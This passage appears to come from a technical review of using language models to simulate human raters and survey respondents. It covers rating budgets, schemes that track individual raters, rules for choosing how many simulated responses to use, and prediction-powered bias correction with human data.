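Three ratings per item can also be enough for some purposes that do involve disagreement. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* compared models trained on majority labels with models trained on label shares from up to 100 people per item. Label shares from three people gave 81 per cent of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 people gave, and shares from ten people gave 91 per cent. But for predicting which items would divide people, three people gave only 51 per cent of the improvement, and 20 gave 89 per cent. These figures concern training data, and the items stayed the same, so they don't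 show how to divide a budget between items and raters.

### Keeping track of who rated what

Korn and Welty explain the choice with a restaurant example. A researcher can ask 1,000 people to try one meal each, or ask 20 people to try the same 50 meals. Both plans produce 1,000 ratings, but the second also uses far fewer people. The simulator in *Forest vs Tree* can't represent that difference, because it draws every rating independently and has no raters who persist across items.

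In their follow-up of May 2026, Pandita and colleagues dealt with this by resampling real ratings that carry rater identifiers. They compared three schemes:

- The crossed scheme draws a set of items and a set of raters, and uses each chosen rater's ratings of all the chosen items. It requires a dataset like DICES, in which everyone rated everything.
- The item-by-item scheme draws items, then draws raters separately for each one. It ignores what the same people did on other items.
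- The batch scheme draws whole batches of items and uses the same raters throughout a batch. It suits Toxicity, where each group of raters worked through 20 comments.

Models A and B each receive a fresh draw of raters for the same items, and the toolkit then replaces a fraction ε of Model B's answers at random. Each figure in the table is the smallest budget that separated the models, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets. MAE here means the average gap between label shares.

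| Dataset and scheme | Accuracy, ε = 0.3 | MAE, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy, ε = 0.2 | MAE, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, item by item | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) | 25,000 (20) | 1,000 (80) |
| DICES, crossed | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | None up to 50,000 | 2,500 (100) |
| Toxicity, item by item | 500 (1) | 500 (9) | 1,000 (1) | 1,000 (8) |
| Toxicity, batch | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) | 5,000 (1) | 2,500 (10) |

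On DICES with ε at 0.3, MAE separated the models with 1,000 ratings under both schemes. But the best design had 40 ratings per item when the simulation ignored rater identity and 100 in the crossed scheme, which tracks it. In the crossed scheme, the number of ratings per item is also the number of distinct raters. Only adding raters averages out differences in their severity, which would explain why the best design used more raters and fewer items. The best number could be higher, since 100 was the most that Pandita and colleagues tried.

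Tracking raters mattered more when the models were closer. With ε at 0.2, tracking raters raised the number of ratings needed for MAE from 1,000 to 2,500, and accuracy could no longer separate the models with any number of ratings. D3code, which was tested only with the item-by-item scheme, also needed 1,000 ratings for MAE at the larger ε, with 100 per item.

On Toxicity, the batch scheme raised the budget for accuracy from 500 to 2,500 ratings. The best design still had one rating per comment, but each person now supplied 20 ratings. If the errors within each group of 20 have correlation ρ, the variance of the average rating grows by a factor of 1 + 19ρ. A fivefold increase would correspond to a correlation of about 0.21 if shared raters were the only cause. Pandita and colleagues tested only certain budgets, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. Even a correlation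 of 0.05 between one person's errors would roughly double the number of ratings needed.

### DICES with only five raters

Under the same item-by-item scheme, accuracy needed 5,000 ratings on DICES but 500 on Toxicity. To see whether the number of raters could explain the difference, Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, kept all its conversations and ran the experiments again. The p-values then followed much the same pattern as those for Toxicity, where five people rated each comment. The researchers suggest that the small number of raters causes the pattern in both datasets.

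Resampling can produce this pattern because it treats the available raters as the whole population and draws both model A's answers and the human ratings from them. With five raters, a rating is therefore compared with itself a fifth of the time, and always matches. On the comment that 70 per cent of people find toxic, a single answer from A should match a single human rating 58 per cent of the time, but with a pool of five it would match about 66 per cent of the time. If B replaces 30 per cent of its answers with coin flips, the pool of five raises its expected disadvantage from 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many ratings, so a pool of five would make the number of ratings needed look about a quarter of its real size.

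A researcher who plans a study by resampling an ordinary dataset could therefore collect far too few ratings. It also follows that the 9 or 20 ratings per comment in the best designs for Toxicity are repeated draws from the same five people, rather than ratings from 9 or 20 different people.

The fitted model in *Forest vs Tree* avoids this problem. For accuracy on Toxicity, it gave a budget of 2,500 ratings, five times as high as resampling did. But on DICES, the fitted model gave 1,000 ratings and resampling gave 5,000. The two studies also add noise to model B differently, which may explain part of these differences. Either way, the choice of simulation method can change a recommended budget about fivefold, as much as tracking raters did on Toxicity, so a figure like 1,000 is only a rough guide.

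### From ranking models to measuring a crowd

All these budgets measure how many ratings a test needs to tell two models apart. They don't show when a simulated distribution stops changing or how close it is to the human one. A test may need tens of thousands of ratings to tell two excellent simulators apart, even though it can easily separate two poor ones.

A pass/fail verdict also tends to stabilise with fewer items than the statistic behind it. *AltRA-Test* reports that models which pass its comparison with human annotators on 300 items usually pass on about 100, although the statistic is still changing at that point. Three human ratings per item were mostly enough for that test. In six cases, a model failed with three ratings but passed with ten, and all six were borderline.

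The effect of human noise does carry over, but a simulated crowd has an advantage over the models in these contests. The toolkit gives each model only as many answers per item as there are human ratings. A simulated crowd can supply many more, which removes the noise on its side. By the square-root law, a perfect simulator's distance from people is as noisy with five human ratings and unlimited simulated ones as with ten of each. A simulated crowd may therefore need only about half as many human ratings per item as these studies recommend.

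The finding that one rating per item can separate models is less safe to apply to simulated crowds, because Model B's flaw is random noise, whereas simulated crowds often vary too little. For the same comment, the table compares a faithful crowd with one whose raters all say "toxic". It assumes unlimited simulated raters and also gives the squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between the label shares.

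| Human ratings | Total variation: faithful | Total variation: always "toxic" | Squared error: faithful | Squared error: always "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

With one human rating per item, total variation distance ranks the less faithful crowd higher, and adding items only makes that wrong ranking more certain. Squared error ranks the faithful crowd higher even with one rating per item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* describes squared error as a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning the true distribution always has the best expected score. The minimum number of ratings per item therefore depends partly on the choice of measure, which is easy to change.

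Squared error can also be corrected for the number of human ratings. Li and colleagues show that m independent human labels have an expected squared error of J/m, where J is the chance that two random people disagree about an item, averaged over items. For the comment above, J is 0.42, and subtracting 0.42/m from each crowd's squared error leaves 0 for the faithful crowd and 0.18 for the other, whatever the number of human ratings. If the simulated crowd is small, the researcher also has to subtract the same kind of term for its raters. For a scale from 1 to 5, the method works with cumulative shares, which account for how far apart the ratings are.

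A researcher can estimate J from as few as two ratings per item, because the estimate requires only pairs of people who rated the same item. Two ratings on each of many items are therefore enough to measure how far a simulated crowd is from people on average, provided that the ratings come from many different people. Estimating how opinion divides on a particular comment takes many more ratings. If 70 per cent of people find a comment toxic, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 80 ratings of that comment.

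## Choosing the number of simulated responses from human data

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, choose the number of simulated responses by checking them against people's answers to similar questions. They aim for a confidence interval that contains the human average even if the language model is biased. The point where an error curve flattens is a poor guide to how many responses to use, because the curve can flatten while the simulated crowd is still wrong.

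### False precision

In their example, 40 per cent of people would answer yes to a question, but the model answers yes 60 per cent of the time. If a share ȳ of k simulated responses say yes, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

ȳ ± 1.96 × √(ȳ[1 − ȳ]/k).

When ȳ is 0.6, the interval extends 0.96/√k to either side. At 23 responses that is 0.20, just enough to reach the human share of 0.4. With more responses, the interval is on average too narrow to include it. In the single random run that Huang and colleagues plot, the interval misses 0.4 from 18 responses onwards. The table gives the interval around 0.6 and the chance, calculated with the normal approximation, that an interval from a new set of responses contains 0.4.

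| Simulated responses | Interval around 0.6 | Chance of containing 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 75% |
| 23 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.46 to 0.74 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 2% |

The extra responses improve the estimate, lowering its RMSE from 0.25 with ten responses to 0.20 with an unlimited number. They also make the interval misleading, because its formula allows for sampling error but not for the model's bias. The error curve doesn't show this problem. It comes within 5 per cent of its plateau at about 59 responses, when the interval has only a 12 per cent chance of containing the human share. The same could happen at the plateau of 50 to 100 simulated respondents that Wang and colleagues reported.

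### The selection rule

Huang and colleagues choose k as follows:

1. Gather calibration questions, which resemble the new question and which people have already answered.
2. Simulate a large number of responses to each calibration question and to the new one.
3. For each k, compute an interval for every calibration question from its first k simulated responses.
4. Find the miss rate at that k, which is the share of calibration questions whose human average lies outside the interval.
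5. Choose the largest k for which the miss rate, there and at every smaller k, is no more than half the allowed level.
6. Compute the interval for the new question from its first k simulated responses.

If the allowed level is 5 per cent and there are 231 calibration questions, the rule permits five misses and stops before the sixth. With fewer than 40 questions, it permits no misses.

The rule halves the allowed miss rate, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, because the human averages are also estimates. Suppose an interval lies entirely above the true human average. The average among the people who answered is about equally likely to be above or below the true one. If it is below, it also lies outside the interval, and the researcher counts a miss. If it is above, it may fall inside the interval, and the miss goes uncounted. The observed miss rate is therefore at least about half the true rate, so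 keeping the observed rate below 2.5 per cent keeps the true rate below about 5 per cent. With hundreds of human answers per question, few misses go uncounted, and the halving makes the rule stricter than necessary.

The intervals also need a widening factor, C, which multiplies their width by √C. Even with a perfect simulator, an ordinary 95 per cent interval misses the true average 5 per cent of the time, so any bias pushes the miss rate above the allowed 5 per cent at every k. With C at 2, a perfect simulator's interval would miss only about 0.6 per cent of the time, which leaves room for some bias. In the example, the widened interval contains the human share at least 95 per cent of the time up to about seven responses.

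The usual formula fails for very small samples. A single yes/no response has no spread, so the interval has zero width and the rule would stop immediately. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues use a wider interval based on the empirical Bernstein bound, with an extra term that is very large when k is small.

They also generalise the rule to quantities with several parts, such as the shares of people choosing each of five options. For each calibration question, the researcher replaces the human average with a confidence region based on the human answers, and counts a miss unless that whole region lies inside the simulated one. This version could in principle be used for a whole rating distribution, but their experiments cover only averages and proportions.

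### What the guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues prove that the final interval contains the true human average with a probability of at least 1 − α − √(2/m), where α is the allowed miss rate and m is the number of calibration questions. The proof assumes that the average from a human sample is equally likely to fall on either side of the true one. With 231 calibration questions and α at 5 per cent, the guaranteed probability is about 86 per cent. Raising it to within one percentage point of the 95 per cent target would take 20,000 questions. The bound is pessimistic, since the miss rates they estimated on held-out questions were generally close to α or below it.

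The probability is an average over questions, so a method that meets the 95 per cent target could still miss every question on a rare topic. The proof also assumes that the new question comes from the same pool as the calibration questions. If a researcher calibrates the rule on familiar political topics, the guarantee doesn't extend to a question about an event the model has never encountered.

The chosen k is also lower when there are few human answers per question, because noise in the human averages causes extra misses. By the normal approximation, with C at 2 and an allowed miss rate of 5 per cent, even a perfect simulator would get a k of only about half the number of human answers per question. The rule would give about four simulated responses for nine ratings per comment, as in the offensiveness data, and about 210 for 400 answers per question. So a small k, like a high plateau,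 can result from a shortage of human data.

### How many people a model is worth

Huang and colleagues also use the chosen number to measure the model's quality. They imagine the model as a machine with κ people inside, drawn at random from the population, and compare it to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine that concealed a human player. For each query, the machine picks one of these people at random and returns that person's answer. With unlimited queries, one could learn the average answer of the κ people exactly, but it would still differ from the population average because they are only a small sample. Dividing k by C estimates κ, the number of people the model is equivalent to.

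The argument depends on a standardised gap between the human share μ and the model's share μₛ:

Δ = (μ − μₛ)² / (μₛ[1 − μₛ]).

In the hidden-population model, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ. Huang and colleagues prove that, as C grows, k/C approaches roughly 1.96²/Δ for a 95 per cent interval, where Δ is a value that about 95 per cent of questions stay below. In the example, Δ is 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17, which makes the model worth 23 people. This matches the earlier figure because an ordinary interval from 23 people would extend 0.20 to either side.

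However, a model that is wrong by 0.20 on every question is less accurate than a sample of 23 people. The share among 23 people would typically be wrong by only about 0.10, and by more than 0.20 about 5 per cent of the time. The model's typical error matches that of six people. The measure compares nearly the worst errors of the model and the sample, so it overstates the accuracy of a model whose errors are all about the same size.

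The measure also favours models that give varied answers. If 70 per cent of people say yes, a model that says yes 90 per cent of the time and one that says yes 50 per cent of the time are both wrong by 20 percentage points. If each model's standardised gap were the same on every question, the first would be worth about nine people and the second about 24. This helps detect crowds whose members nearly all give the same answer, but it means the measure doesn't reflect accuracy alone.

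The proofs cover only yes/no answers. They also give only a lower bound on k/C, roughly proportional to κ, and k/C can be far larger. For example, if everyone had a 40 per cent chance of answering yes to a question, a single hidden person would reproduce the population's answers exactly, and k would have no limit. The measure also differs from the effective number of raters in a panel, which depends on how strongly the raters' errors are correlated.

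The theory also requires a large C. In the example, the normal approximation gives a k/C of only about 4 when C is 2, 12 when C is 10 and 19 when C is 100. But when Huang and colleagues varied C for GPT-5 mini, k/C changed by less than 2, probably because their Bernstein intervals are so wide that the sampling error of the simulated responses matters little.

### Results for opinions and school mathematics

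Huang and colleagues tested the rule on two datasets. OpinionQA contains Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. The researchers used 385 of its questions, each with at least 400 answers, converted the five options to scores from −1 to 1 and estimated the average score. EEDI contains pupils' answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions. The researchers also used 412 of these questions, each with at least 100 answers, and estimated the share of pupils who answered correctly. The models answered as people with profiles drawn from the real respondents.

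The 2025 conference version gives the chosen k, averaged over 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets. The percentages in the table are allowed miss rates.

| Source of answers | Opinions, 5% | Opinions, 20% | Mathematics, 5% | Mathematics, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 | 69 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46 | 48 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 45 | 10.4 | 10.9 |
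| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 44 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36 | 45 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 45 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 35 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 38 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Random answers | 17 | 20 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

On the opinion questions, every model had a higher k than random answers. On the mathematics questions with a 5 per cent allowance, random answers did as well as GPT-4o and better than five of the other six models. This may be because the simulated pupils' profiles gave only age, gender and eligibility for free school meals, and nothing about mathematical ability. The random answers also show that the guarantee applies to the interval and not to the simulator. Their held-out miss rates were also close to or below the target, because the rule gave them wide intervals.

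The best number of simulated responses, k, can't be transferred from one model or subject to another, and even for a given model it can only be estimated roughly. In the expanded June 2026 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues compared the chosen k with the largest k that would have worked on the test questions. For opinion questions at a 5 per cent allowance, the 95th percentile of the difference ranged from 24 to 51 per cent, depending on the model.

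The expanded version divides k by C. By this measure, GPT-4o is equivalent to about 58 people on the opinion questions, and no model is equivalent to more than about 20 on the mathematics questions. The conference version's k of 54 for GPT-4o would correspond to only 27 people if C was 2, as in its illustration. The estimate therefore seems to have roughly doubled between versions.

The figure of 58 also depends on the Bernstein intervals, which extend

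s × √(2C × ln(4/α)/k) + 7CM × ln(4/α)/(3[k − 1])

to either side of the simulated average. Here s is the standard deviation of the simulated scores and M is the range of the scale, which is 2. If GPT-4o is worth 58 people with C at 2, its k is about 116. With α at 5 per cent, the second term alone is then 0.36. If s is 0.5, the whole interval extends 0.55 to either side, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1. An ordinary 95 per cent interval around the average of 58 real people with the same spread would extend 0.13, and one that extended 0.55 would need only about three people. The measure may still rank models sensibly, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o can replace a sample of 58 people.

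### CrowdLLM's confidence interval

Lin and colleagues derive an interval for CrowdLLM that requires human answers to the question itself. Its half-width (see the section on sampling theory) is a tolerance for training error, ε₀, plus a sampling term. Part of the sampling term shrinks only with more human answers. The table applies the formula to a perfect simulator of the earlier worked item, where people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.10. Its values rest on the assumptions that the simulated raters answer independently of the people they stand in for and that all their variation comes from their personal biases.

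| Human answers | Simulated raters | ε₀ | Sampling term | Total half-width | Ordinary interval from the human answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 1.55 | 1.12 | 2.67 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.01 | 2.56 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.55 | 0.31 | 1.86 | 0.21 |

Going from 20 to 1,000 simulated raters barely narrows the interval, while going from nine to a hundred human answers removes most of the sampling term. But in every row the interval is much wider than the one a researcher would get without the simulator. With nine human answers, the interval covers the entire five-point scale when the average is 3. A trained generator should match individuals better than independent draws do, which would reduce both terms, but ε₀ would still be 1.10 if the generator gave every person the human average.

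The theorem is also asymptotic. It describes what happens as the numbers of human answers and simulated raters grow without limit in a fixed ratio, so it gives no guarantee for nine ratings.

The interval needs ε₀ because it is centred on the uncorrected simulated average. One could also use the human answers in the formula to estimate and remove the simulator's bias.

### Prediction-powered inference

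Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 and on which Lin and colleagues build their theorem, makes this correction. The researcher needs a group of people who have answered the question, simulated answers for those same people, and simulated answers for many others. The estimate of the human average is

average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer).

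Suppose 40 of 100 people say yes, while the model predicts yes for 60 of the same 100 and for 61 per cent of 10,000 others. The model's yes rate is 20 percentage points too high among the 100 people whose answers are known, so the corrected estimate is 61 − 20, or 41 per cent. Without the correction, the 10,000 simulated answers would give an estimate of 61 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of only about one point either side.

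The researcher builds an interval by combining a confidence set for the model's average error with one for the average simulated answer. If one set has a 4 per cent chance of missing the true value and the other has a 1 per cent chance, the combined interval misses at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds however poor the model is, because a poor model only widens the interval.

With a very large number of simulated answers, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between human and simulated answers. If σₕ is the standard deviation of the human answers and σ_d that of the differences, n human answers are as useful as

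n × σₕ²/σ_d²

would be without the model. In the example, this effective sample size depends on which people the model gets wrong. If it correctly predicts all 40 people who say yes and wrongly adds 20 others, the 100 human answers are worth 150. If its yes answers are unrelated to people's real ones, they are worth only 50, so the correction makes the estimate less precise than the human answers alone.

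Giving the simulated answers less weight avoids this loss. With the best weight, the effective sample size is n/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Effective size of 100 human answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

A simulator can therefore reproduce a rating distribution perfectly without reducing the number of human answers the researcher needs. If it gives the right share of each rating but can't predict which people give which rating, the correlation between its answers and theirs is zero. The researcher could rely on such a simulator only after using human answers to confirm that its distribution is right.

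Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, measured the benefit on two panel surveys about nutrition, politics and economics. Simulated answers alone had a bias of 24 to 86 per cent. Correcting them with human answers brought the bias below 5 per cent, but increased the effective sample size by at most 14 per cent. At best, a researcher could have reached the same precision with about 12 per cent fewer people. By the formula above, a 14 per cent gain corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 between real and simulated answers.

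A fixed number of human answers can be divided between fine-tuning the model and correcting its estimates. Researchers commonly use all of them for fine-tuning, but Krsteski and colleagues found that using most of them for correction gave far more effective estimates. Correction removes the average bias directly, whereas fine-tuning leaves an unknown amount in place.

The savings could be larger for an average over many items, such as the mean offensiveness of all the comments on a website. The researcher would compare human and simulated averages for a random sample of comments, and the savings would depend on how well the model predicts differences between comments rather than between people. If the two sets of averages correlated at 0.77, as they did for the survey questions of Ahn and colleagues, accurate human averages for 100 comments, combined with simulated averages for many thousands,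 would be as useful as human averages alone for about 246. This would correct only the overall mean, so the simulated ratings of any single comment could still have the wrong average and spread.
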